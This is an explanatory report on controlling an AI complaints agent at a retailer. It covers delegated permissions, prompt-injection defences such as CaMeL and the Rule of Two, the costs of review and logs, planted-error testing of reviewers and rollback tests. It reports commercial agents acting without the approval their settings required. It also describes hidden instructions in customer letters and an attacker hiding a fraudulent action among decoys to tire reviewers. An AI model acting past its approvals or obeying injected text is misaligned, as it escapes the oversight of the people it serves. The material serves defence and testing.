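Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for controlling what agents do.

| Requirement | What it means for the complaints agent |
|---|---|
| Attribution | Staff can trace every refund to the employee who accepted it |
| Explicit delegation | The token specifies the action, order, amount and time limit |
| Narrowing authority | If the agent passes work to a second agent, the second can do no more than the first |
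| Limits on combined effects | The agent can't combine permitted actions to do or learn more than the task needs |
| Limits in time | The agent's authority ends when the case closes or the employee withdraws it |
| Enforcement at each call | Software outside the model can refuse the call |
| Protected audit record | The agent can't alter the log, and staff can use it to explain or contest an action |

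The researchers rated how well ten kinds of mechanism, such as workload credentials and sandboxes, met each requirement. Limits on combined effects were the least covered requirement, as eight of the ten mechanisms did not cover them and the other two did so only partially. For each of the other requirements, at least one mechanism offered substantial coverage within its intended scope.

Two of the researchers assigned the ratings, and many of their sources had not been peer-reviewed. "None" means only that they found nothing in the works they reviewed. But the result is plausible, because most permission systems check one call at a time.

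Combined payments are fairly easy to limit because a payment system can add them up, but combined information is harder. A customer's address, her delivery times and a note that she is away until the 20th are each useful for handling a complaint. Together they reveal when her home will be empty, even though the agent had permission to read each one. Counting the reads wouldn't help much, since three facts that are harmless separately may reveal more together than 30 others would.

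Surapani and colleagues suggest that an agent should not automatically keep its permission to write or send after reading untrusted content. The retailer's software could require a new check before the agent sends anything in a session where it has opened a customer's letter. That would limit leaks to outsiders, but not what the agent could infer and show to an employee.

A single agent that reads letters, opens files and sends replies can already leak data, so limits on combined effects seem more urgent for the retailer than the researchers suggest. They consider these limits less urgent than attribution and enforcement for an organisation with one agent and a fixed set of tools.

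### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" (October 2025), which is meant to address dangerous combinations, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If the task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work without supervision.

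The complaints agent has all three. The retailer already has employees approve replies and accept refunds, which provides the supervision. It could also split the work so that one session reads the letter and another pays the refund using only the employee's recorded decision. The split would fail if the first session passed a summary to the second, because the summary could include instructions hidden in the letter.

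The rule is easy to apply from a list of the agent's actions, but it is coarse. An agent that reads strangers' letters and adds notes to a public page complies if it has no access to private data, yet someone could still lead it to publish false information.

CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, goes further by preventing untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions (Debenedetti et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which can't use tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks each tool call against a policy.

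Suppose an employee asks the agent to find the order number in a letter and look up the delivery date. The letter could contain a false order number, but it couldn't add a payment to the plan. If the plan did include a payment, the policy could block an amount that came from the letter. CaMeL wouldn't stop a customer from lying about how the lid broke, since the agent would treat her account as information rather than as an instruction.

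With this protection, agents complete fewer tasks. In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. If the retailer saw the same seven-point drop, staff would have to handle about 70 more cases a week. The drop could be larger, because the right next step in a complaint often depends on what the letter says. Before the letter is read, an instruction such as "deal with this complaint" gives the planning model very little information.

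Michael and Roesner also note that such designs struggle to stay flexible while the agent is running. They add that developers have not yet extended CaMeL to let individual users set their own permissions.

### Permission systems in research and in products

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 for systems that apply a user's permissions to an agent. They identified three common aims: low effort for the user, rules with a precise formal basis, and deterministic enforcement, which gives the same result every time. Twelve proposals addressed the first aim, 11 the second and 12 the third, but none achieved all three. To save users effort, designers often let them write rules in ordinary language or had a model predict the rules, which makes the rules harder to make precise.

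Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later. This matters at the retailer because an employee who moves from customer service to marketing shouldn't keep her power to delegate refunds.

They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most either asked for permission often or left the decision to another model. The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking when they had set one of its permissions to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, where it opened Gmail without the approval that the ordinary chat required.

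Michael and Roesner could observe these products only from the outside, and the companies may have changed them since. Even so, the retailer shouldn't assume that a setting works as its label suggests. It can choose "Needs approval", ask the agent to carry out the action, and see whether the agent goes ahead without approval.

### Permitted actions that nobody intended

An agent can follow every permission rule and still do the wrong thing. Suppose an employee asks the complaints agent to close duplicate complaints. One customer has written twice, first about the grinder and then about a kettle, and the agent closes the complaint about the kettle as a duplicate. The agent has permission to close complaints, the employee has permission to delegate that task, and one closure is well within any limit.

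*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that existing systems usually control agents through tools, arguments, resources or provider permissions. These describe the action but not what the user wanted from it, so Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. Signed approvals are also limited. Surapani and colleagues point out that an approval can prove that someone's key authorised a task, but not that the person foresaw a particular result.

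One response is to turn each request into narrower permissions, so that "close duplicate complaints" doesn't become permission to close any complaint. A model could do this, but it would then be helping to write its own limits, and hidden text might cause it to make them too wide. Surapani and colleagues suggest showing the proposed permissions to the user or preparing templates for common tasks. Automated checks of intent can catch some of the remaining mistakes but miss others.

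The retailer's template for duplicates could require both complaints to concern the same order. The software would then have left the complaint about the kettle open. But someone at the retailer would have had to think of that rule in advance, and it wouldn't help a customer who wrote twice about one order, first to report a cracked lid and then to report that the lid had cut her hand.

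## Combining the controls and weighing their costs

The retailer now has a control for each function. But the agent uses the output of one function as input to the next, so a mistake that gets past one control reaches the others in a different form. Each check also takes staff time, and some checks cost more than the mistakes they prevent.

### One error in five functions

Suppose a customer buys a blender for €85, changes her mind and writes to the retailer, "I will post it back on 6 May." The retailer refunds unwanted goods once they arrive. Its agent misreads the letter and writes in its summary that she returned the blender on 6 May.

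| Function | What the agent does | What the paired control can do |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise | Writes that the customer has returned the blender | The citation shows her own words beside the claim |
| Recommend | Proposes a refund because the blender is back | The evidence panel shows the same words, if the software takes them from the letter and not from the summary |
| Trigger | Pays €85 after an employee accepts the proposal | Nothing, because the order, the card and the amount all comply with the refund policy |
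| Update | Marks the blender as returned | The log can restore the record but can't recover the money |
| Draft | Thanks the customer for returning the blender | The employee approves a letter that agrees with the record |

The citation should stop this error. The employee can see in a few seconds that "will post" doesn't mean "returned", before anyone relies on the claim. Once the agent has updated the record, the retailer may sell the missing blender to someone else.

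The permission boundary could also catch the error if it used information that the agent didn't write. For example, the payment system could refund unwanted goods only after the warehouse has scanned the parcel.

Here the employee has to read the same sentence twice, once for the citation and once for the evidence panel. She should confirm it once, and the software should reuse that confirmation.

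Duplicate checks can also give false comfort. If two reviewers each catch half of all errors and their misses are independent, a quarter of the errors get through. If both work from the same faulty summary, they may miss the same errors, in which case half get through despite the extra work.

### Checking at each handover

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured how errors change as they pass through a chain of four agents. The first agent extracted figures from company filings, and the others calculated changes, wrote a report and reviewed it. The researchers planted 346 wrong figures in the first agent's output. Without access to the filings, GPT-4o flagged 72% of the errors at that stage but only 51% in the final report. By then, a wrong cost figure might have become a percentage rise and then a sentence about the company's difficulties.

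In a second test, software compared the figures with reference values. With no check, 60.7% of the wrong figures remained at the end. A single check of the final report only reduced this to 58.4%, while checks after every handover reduced it to 16.2%. The check after the first agent caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three checks together caught 76.9%.

The comparison gave early checks an advantage, because the final check could detect an error but not correct it. The software also had the right figures, which the retailer's software won't have for most claims in a complaint. The experiment used older models and only financial text, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The mechanism still applies to the blender, though, because a claim is easiest to compare with the customer's words before the agent turns it into advice.

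Finding an error doesn't guarantee that the next agent will correct it. In about a third of the cases that the checks caught, the next agent dropped the wrong figure without putting in the right one. So when the employee corrects the summary, the software should discard any recommendation or draft based on the old version and have the agent write a new one.

Errors can also fade without any check, as about 39% of the planted figures did. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, model how each agent amplifies, weakens or corrects the errors it receives. Their predictions of how far errors would spread had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual spread, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. The retailer could use the same approach on a small scale by recording where each mistake began and which steps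 it survived, then adding checks where most mistakes get through.

### The cost of approval and the cost of a log

To decide whether a check is worthwhile, a company can compare the average cost per action with and without it. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of getting an action wrong (*p*), and an error costs $50 (*L*). A reviewer who earns $24 an hour spends a minute on each action, which costs $0.40 (*c*), and catches half of the errors (*d* = 0.5). Alternatively, the company can keep a reversible log, with which staff find 90% of errors in time (*q* = 0.9) and reverse each one for $5 (*r*).

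no control: pL = $1.00

approval: c + p(1 − d)L = $0.90

reversible log: p(qr + (1 − q)L) = $0.19

The log's figure leaves out the cost of running it. The log is still much cheaper because the company pays for repairs only when something goes wrong, but pays for approval every time.

The result changes if nobody can reverse the action. For a sent email, *q* is zero and the log saves nothing.

| Action | No control | Approval | Log |
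|---|---|---|---|
| Update to a record, reviewer catches 50% | $1.00 | $0.90 | $0.19 |
| Sent email, reviewer catches 50% | $1.00 | $0.90 | $1.00 |
| Sent email, reviewer catches 13.6% | $1.00 | $1.26 | $1.00 |

The last row uses the catch rate from Anthropic's study of coding prompts. At that rate, approval is worse than no control, because the company spends $0.40 to prevent less than $0.14 of expected losses. With these figures, a reviewer has to catch more than 40% of errors to justify the time.

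Weather forecasters have long used a similar rule. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies it to AI systems and recommends review whenever the chance of a fault exceeds *c/L*, the cost of review divided by the loss. For the company, *c/L* is 0.8%, so it would review its emails. But this version assumes that review always prevents the loss. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for errors that remain after review. In the notation used here, its condition becomes *p* > *c/(dL)*. The threshold is then 1.6% for a reviewer who catches half the errors and 5.9% for one who catches 13.6%.

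The same arithmetic shows when a second control costs more than it saves. If the company adds approval to an action that it already logs, the total rises from $0.19 to about $0.50, because reviewers would cost $0.40 and prevent less than $0.10 of the remaining loss. With the other figures unchanged, adding approval saves money only if an error costs more than $355.

A simulation in *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also supports matching the control to whether an action is reversible. The simulated agents took 20 actions per task, and the system could test reversible changes in isolation or send serious irreversible actions to a person for approval. A harmful error occurred in 7.0% of tasks, compared with 15.5% when the system could only verify actions using the same amount of computing. However, the simulation assumed that approval eliminates 96% of errors. People in Anthropic's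 study caught far fewer, so the real benefit could be much smaller.

### What the formulas omit

An average cost can obscure rare disasters. If one action in 10,000 causes a $100,000 loss, that adds $10 to the average cost per action, ten times what all the ordinary errors add. Few companies have enough data to estimate such a small probability. For actions that could cause such a loss, a permission boundary that makes the worst outcome impossible is safer than relying on a guessed probability.

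*L* also usually means the company's own loss. If the agent sends one customer's address to another, the company may only have to apologise, while the customer could be in danger from a former partner. The company has to include that harm in *L* deliberately. It also can't use the formula to avoid legal duties. If the law requires human oversight, the company has to provide it even when the arithmetic favours a log.

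The formulas also treat errors as independent, but a single fault can cause many errors at once. If a formatting job drops 300 flat numbers in one night, staff may not be able to handle all the repairs. Correlated errors can also defeat approval. For example, a reviewer who believes an incorrect refund period will approve every letter that repeats it.

Errors can also pass from one unreviewed action to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a conceptual model in which the harm per action rises with the share of actions left unreviewed. In its example, the expected harm from an unreviewed action is a third of the cost of a review, so reviewing nothing would be cheapest if errors didn't spread. Once their spread is included, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a few checks early in a case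 can be worthwhile even if checking every action isn't.

### An experiment with user-written rules

People can also write rules in advance instead of deciding on each action as it comes up. Ting Yan tested this approach in August 2026 in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Yan registered the hypotheses and methods before collecting data for the main tests.

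The 113 participants lived in the United States and didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass and to read the user's private messages.

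One group approved or refused every action. In the automated review group, a model had already allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining participants set four rules before the day began. They chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

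| | Approval of each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

User-written rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. They trailed approval of each action by an adjusted 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and automated review by 14.5 points (3.2 to 25.8). After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from approval of each action remained statistically reliable. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the study found no reliable saving in total time. Participants in all three groups completed most of the necessary actions.

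The rules blocked so little because most of them left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules. These rules produced 199 prompts about overreach, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 cases of overreach ran under "do it automatically" rules, while "never" rules blocked 31.

The approval rates of 40%, 46% and 67% don't prove that writing rules made people more permissive. The first two groups saw all seven cases of overreach, but people with rules saw only those they had asked to see. Someone who chose "never" for private data didn't get prompts for those requests, which they might have refused.

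That difference can't account for the whole gap in this sample. If we count every case participants didn't see as a refusal, they still approved 133 of 245, or 54%. But the groups also differed in when they made decisions and how many prompts they answered, so we can't tell from this experiment why approval was higher.

The assignment was also not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the rules group, which had 16 participants in the original random sample. The gaps in that sample were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but less precise. Participants had no money or private data at stake, and they supervised only one short day.

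The protection that "ask" gives the retailer therefore depends on what a person does when the prompt appears, so "ask" is not a safe middle option between "allow" and "never". But "never" blocked 11 necessary actions in the experiment. In the automated review group, the model referred ten actions to a person, including every case of overreach. If the software had refused all ten outright, it would have blocked all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions.

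The participants had to write broad rules without knowing which requests would follow. The retailer can read old complaints first and write narrower rules, such as "never open another customer's file". People's impressions are a poor guide to how well such rules work, since participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

### Speed, attention, privacy and usefulness

The $0.40 price of a review covers the reviewer's minute but not the delay for everyone waiting behind that draft. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds this delay to a model of how long people should spend checking AI drafts. Delays can rise steeply when reviewers are busy. In a simple queueing model with random arrivals, if a reviewer receives 50 drafts an hour and averages one minute on each, a draft waits about five minutes on average. If she averages 66 seconds, the wait rises to about 12 minutes. The retailer could review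 urgent safety complaints first, or stop reviewing messages that do little harm when wrong.

Reviewers' attention is also limited, so a control on one function can weaken another. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer of 125 coding actions who catches every dangerous one for the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review. When the software sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions, even though the software let some dangerous actions pass without review.

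Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless decoys. If the software sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 decoys give the attack a 40% chance of success. If it sends 26%, the attack starts to work only at about 100 decoys. These results depend on an assumed rate of reviewer fatigue, which Turan didn't measure in people. Still, someone could try this on the retailer by sending dozens of ordinary complaints before a fraudulent one.

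Privacy suffers when every control keeps its own record. The blender letter could end up in the summary, the evidence panel, the approval record and the change log. The retailer can instead store the letter once and have each record refer to it. Approval records also show how quickly each employee works. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, warn that recording professionals' work raises questions of consent and confidentiality, which organisations should settle before recording begins. The retailer should tell staff what it records and restrict who can see it.

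Narrow permissions make an agent less useful, and how much less depends on where the retailer sets the limit. Suppose two of the agent's 40 daily refunds exceed the €100 cap and staff take five minutes to handle each one. The cap then adds ten minutes of staff work a day. A €30 cap might send 25 refunds to staff, which would take more than two hours and leave less time for disputed cases.

### Relaxing controls as an agent builds a record

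An agent's good record can justify fewer checks. In the cost example, reviewing emails before they are sent saves money as long as more than 1.6% of them are wrong. If the true error rate falls to 0.5%, each review costs $0.40 but prevents only $0.125 of expected loss. Dropping the review would also leave staff fresher for difficult complaints.

Weber and Taneja propose that an agent earn autonomy separately for each skill. It can move up a level only if people are correcting it less than before, the correction rate is below a fixed limit, and a named person authorises the change. If quality falls, the software withdraws the autonomy automatically. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly suggests standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks when an agent has a good enough reputation. For high-stakes work, it recommends permissions that depend on the current risk.

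Both *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) and Weber and Taneja raise the main objection, that a low correction rate may reflect inattentive reviewers. If a reviewer catches only half of the errors, a 1% correction rate implies a 2% error rate, so the retailer still needs a carefully checked sample.

The sample also has to be large enough. If the true error rate were 1.6%, the chance of finding no mistakes in 190 independent letters would be 0.984¹⁹⁰, or just under 5%. A carefully checked sample of 190 letters with no mistakes is therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1.6%, while 10 or 20 such letters would be very little evidence.

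Even a large sample of an agent's work may not include an attack, and the agent may produce some of the evidence about its performance itself, such as test results or a history of completed tasks. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, therefore propose a ceiling on the agent's permissions that only the user can change. Permissions can expand or shrink below the ceiling, but good performance can't raise it.

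At the retailer, the ceiling could include the €100 refund cap and the rule that money goes back to the original card. If the agent has a good record, the retailer might let it send routine delivery updates without approval, but would never let it choose a bank account.

Government advice is more cautious. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with other agencies, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. According to Covington's *CISA Releases Guidance on the Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), the guidance also calls for gradual increases in access and autonomy. An agent that pays refunds and reads about customers' injuries would hardly fit the low-risk, non-sensitive category. A retailer that follows this advice might let the agent handle delivery questions on its own but leave injury complaints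 to staff, however good the agent's record.

### When to reset the controls

A record applies to a particular agent doing a particular job. Zhang and Zhang list changes that can make an earlier permission outdated, even if the agent stays below its ceiling. The table applies five of them to the retailer.

| Change | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | The supplier replaces the model | Staff approve every letter again until they have checked a new sample |
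| Tools or access | The agent gains a tool for issuing vouchers | The software blocks the tool until staff have reviewed it and set limits |
| Delegation | The agent starts using a separate translation agent | The translation agent can read the letter but not the customer's file |
| Stage of work | The agent moves from drafting messages to sending them | Staff treat sending as a new permission, with no record behind it |
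| Data source | The agent starts reading public posts about the retailer | Staff approve any action based on those posts |

The retailer may not notice every change, because a supplier can update a model without announcing it. The software should therefore log the version of the model and tools for each action, and suspend any relaxation of controls if a version changes or the supplier doesn't disclose it. Agents that learn during use are harder to track. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that let an agent rewrite its own prompt, skills and memory as it works. Such an agent could invalidate its record without any update from the supplier.

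Not every change needs a full reset. Zhang and Zhang suggest deciding in advance which changes a permission can survive, so correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions needn't bring back approval for every letter. A new model should bring it back, because even a model that is better on average may make mistakes that staff haven't learned to look for. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for managing coding agents, automatically lowers an agent's level of autonomy if an upgrade pushes one of its quality measures past a set limit.

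Resets are practical for common actions because an agent writing 200 replies a day can produce another 190 letters for checking within a day. But if injury complaints arrive only once a week, collecting 190 of them would take more than three and a half years. The supplier would probably replace the model several times before then, so the agent would never build up enough of a record to handle those complaints without approval.

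## Testing whether the controls work

The retailer now has citations, an approval screen, a change log, an evidence panel and a refund policy, but it doesn't know whether anyone reads the cited passages or whether the log can restore a damaged record. Having an approval button doesn't show that human oversight works. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that a test of oversight should measure whether people detect errors, how well they intervene, how much time and mental effort this takes, and whether the system recovers.

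Staff confidence doesn't reliably show whether a control works. In a user study reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

The retailer should set sample sizes and pass marks before it sees any results, so that nobody can lower the standard afterwards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, similarly tells organisations in *Human review* to document the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance.

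### Checking citations and omissions

At five per summary, the agent produces about 5,000 citations a week. Software picks 300 of them at random, and someone who didn't handle the cases compares each claim with the cited passage. At a minute each, this takes five hours. This check estimates precision. To estimate coverage, the checker has to sample claims instead, including those with no citation.

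If all 300 citations are sound, the true error rate may still be above zero. But if it were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 sound citations would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The retailer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. There is a shortcut for samples with no errors:

upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ sample size = 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

If the checker finds errors, the retailer can use the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a percentage. In the formula, *p* is the share of the sample with errors, *n* is the sample size, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

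interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Seven errors in 300 give an interval of 1.1% to 4.7%. An eighth error would push the upper end above 5%, so a retailer that can tolerate a 5% error rate should allow at most seven.

These calculations assume that errors are independent. One misread letter can produce several bad citations in the same summary, so the retailer would learn less from 300 citations in 60 summaries than from 300 spread across the week's 1,000 summaries.

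Software could do some of the checking, but the retailer would have to test it too. *EverydayBench* (2026) planted faults in AI-written answers to test an automated checker. The checker caught 97% of swapped citations when the replacement came from a different website, but 89% when it came from the same site. The same-site figure is more relevant to the retailer because its agent is likely to confuse two letters in the same file.

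The checker also flagged 14 of 120 unmodified items (11.7%). If 2% of the retailer's citations are bad, or 100 a week, software with the same rates would flag 89 of those and about 573 of the 4,900 good ones. Only about one flag in seven would be right, so people would still have to look at the passages.

Omissions need a separate check. The checker reads 60 random files before seeing their summaries and lists every fact that could change the decision, such as an injury. She then looks for each fact in the summary. If all 60 summaries include every listed fact, the retailer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of summaries omit such a fact.

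A person should do this check. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions.

### Planting errors in drafts

To test approval, the retailer adds drafts with known errors to the ordinary queue. One might promise the money in two days instead of ten, and another might ignore a customer's injury. The process that sends messages must block every planted draft, even if a reviewer approves it. The drafts should be about invented customers, so no real customer is left waiting for a reply.

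The retailer records whether the reviewer caught the error, how long she spent and what she edited. If she improves the wording but leaves the wrong date, she has missed the error. The retailer also needs to record how often reviewers reject sound drafts, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error.

The planted errors should include subtle ones, because a retailer that planted only glaring errors would overestimate how often its reviewers catch mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted wrong AI ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check them. The experts detected 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four.

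Suppose reviewers catch 15 of 30 planted errors. The Wilson interval for their catch rate is 33% to 67%. In the earlier cost example, approval was worthwhile only if reviewers caught more than 40% of errors, so this result doesn't show whether it is worthwhile. If they caught 60 of 120, the interval would be 41% to 59%, with its lower end just above 40%. A small sample can still reveal a serious failure. If reviewers caught 5 of 30, the interval would be 7% to 34%, and the retailer could stop the test there because the whole interval is below 40%.

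At ten planted drafts a week, reaching 120 takes 12 weeks. Planting all 120 in one week would be quicker, but reviewers would see far more errors than usual and might become more alert.

### Experience from laboratories and airports

The Houston Forensic Science Center has planted test cases among its analysts' ordinary work since 2015. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, explain that a separate quality division prepares the cases. Its staff invent names and addresses, copy the packaging and wording of real police requests, and submit most items through the police property room. From 2015 to 2018, they submitted 973 samples. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. These figures show that an organisation can hide tests in ordinary work, but they don't measure how accurate the analysts were.

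Hiding the tests matters because people may work differently when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which crime laboratories made more errors on hidden samples than on declared ones. *Blind testing in firearms* adds that declared tests have different packaging and paperwork from routine cases. The retailer can tell reviewers that it plants errors in some drafts without telling them which ones.

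Airports have tested their screeners this way for longer. Software projects X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs onto images of real baggage, and screeners get feedback on whether they spotted them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the projected threats. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score too low to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

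Airports also plant threats to improve detection, because people miss more threats when threats are rare. The retailer's planted errors could improve detection too, so the catch rate may fall if the planting stops. That is a reason to keep planting a few errors every week.

Unrealistic tests are also a problem. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the projected images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible artefact or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those in bags. Screeners might learn to look for the artefacts instead of the weapons. Similarly, the retailer's reviewers might notice that every planted draft concerns a customer with no earlier orders. The retailer should give its invented customers ordinary histories and ask reviewers afterwards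 which drafts they recognised.

Few comparable results exist for people who supervise AI agents. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) found no published test of this kind for the human reviewers who back up automated monitors at leading AI companies. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests such monitors for AI companies, so they have an interest in more testing. Anthropic's planted-command study used paid testers rather than staff doing their own work.

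Pistillo and colleagues recommend measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. At the retailer, this means planting errors before the automated checks run. If those checks stop 12 of 30 errors and reviewers catch nine of the other 18, the remaining nine, or 30% of those planted, get through.

### Why the approval rate is not enough

Suppose reviewers approve 980 of 1,000 replies. If they never reject a sound reply, the approval rate depends on two unknowns:

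approval rate = 1 − share of replies that are wrong × catch rate

An approval rate doesn't show how many errors reviewers miss. If a retailer's reviewers approve 98% of an agent's replies, it could be that 2% are wrong and the reviewers catch all of them. It could also be that 20% are wrong and the reviewers catch a tenth of them, in which case a retailer with 1,000 replies a week sends 180 wrong ones. The override rate, the share of the agent's outputs that people change or reject, has the same weakness.

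Planted errors let the retailer estimate what share of errors reviewers catch, and from that how many replies are wrong. If reviewers reject 20 replies a week for real errors and catch half of the planted ones, about 40 replies a week are wrong. If the catch rate could be between 33% and 67%, the estimate ranges from 60 to 30. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, so the retailer should compare it with a carefully checked sample of approved replies.

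### Limiting each reviewer's workload

The August 2026 framework *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum workload per reviewer for each risk tier and time period. Organisations should track the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, time per item, and the rates of escalation, overrides and planted-error detection. If the workload exceeds the limit, they should slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers.

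The retailer can find its own limit by planting errors. Suppose it randomly assigns days to a load of 30 or 60 replies an hour and plants 60 errors under each load. If reviewers catch 42 errors (70%) at the lighter load and 24 (40%) at the heavier one, the 95% interval for the difference in catch rates is about 13 to 47 percentage points. The heavier load then almost certainly makes reviewers miss more errors, so the limit should be below 60 replies an hour.

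Queue age can show a problem sooner than the catch rate can, because it takes weeks to collect enough planted errors to measure that rate. If the oldest draft normally waits 20 minutes and now waits three hours, reviewers are likely to start rushing.

The framework also suggests replaying past cases. Experienced staff first take plenty of time to work out the right answers, and the retailer then compares those answers with what reviewers catch at their normal pace. This covers mistakes that nobody would have thought to plant.

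### Reversing a run in a copy of the system

To test the log, the retailer copies its customer database and disconnects the copy from email and the courier. It runs a faulty formatting job on 300 addresses, as in the earlier example. Staff then make genuine corrections to 40 of those records and simulate shipments to another 25. An employee who didn't build the log has to reverse the run.

As before, the software should restore 235 records and leave the other 65 to staff. If it reports restoring all 300, it has failed, because it has overwritten 40 later corrections.

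An undo test would miss this fault if nothing changed after the agent's action. In trials reported in *Can You Undo It?*, researchers had an agent create a database table, added a row and then undid the agent's action. The database matched its original state exactly, but the new row was gone. A safeguard that postponed the undo preserved the row. *EvoUndo* (2026) likewise counts a full rollback that loses valid later changes as a failure, even if it restores the old snapshot perfectly. The retailer therefore has to compare the result with what each record should now contain.

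A test of an agent's recovery from an error should also check that nothing else has changed. In *SecondChance* (2026), people judging a recovery checked whether the wrong fields had been restored to their correct values and whether the agent had made any other change without the user's agreement.

Pistillo and colleagues calculate the time to recover by adding the time from the agent's action to the alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to the repair. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A retailer that measured only how quickly staff responded to alerts would miss most of a delay like this.

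### Changing the recommendation but not the evidence

To test whether reviewers follow the evidence or the agent, the retailer takes 60 closed complaints for which experienced staff agree on the right decision. It prepares two versions of each complaint, with identical evidence but opposite recommendations. Software assigns the versions to reviewers at random, and no reviewer sees both versions of the same complaint.

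Suppose reviewers grant a refund in 48 of 60 cases (80%) when the agent recommends one, and in 27 of 60 (45%) when it recommends refusal. The evidence is the same either way, so the recommendation changes the refund rate by 35 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 19 to 51. The interval would be wider if only three or four people made all 120 decisions, because each person's habits affect many cases.

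A reviewer may reasonably follow a reliable agent when the evidence is balanced, so the test uses complaints with a clear answer. The retailer should also count how often reviewers reject correct recommendations, or it might reward staff for distrusting everything.

A test of a control has to measure the final decision, because people who notice that the agent is wrong may not make a better decision. In *EduPanel*, experts agreed less with the planted errors than with correct ratings, but revised their own ratings about as often in both cases (21% and 17%).

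The ICO suggests a related "mystery shopping" exercise, in which testers give deliberately misleading information to a reviewer who disagrees with the AI. At the retailer, a tester could insist that the agent considered everything and see whether the reviewer gives in. Test decisions should never affect a real customer.

### Attempting forbidden calls

In a test environment with the same rules as the live payment system, the retailer attempts calls that each break one line of its refund policy. It requests a refund of €100.01, a second refund on the same order, the 61st refund in 24 hours, a refund on a closed case and a payment to a different card. It also reuses an old token, sends two requests at once for the last place in the daily count, and tries a payment with the agent's stop switch off.

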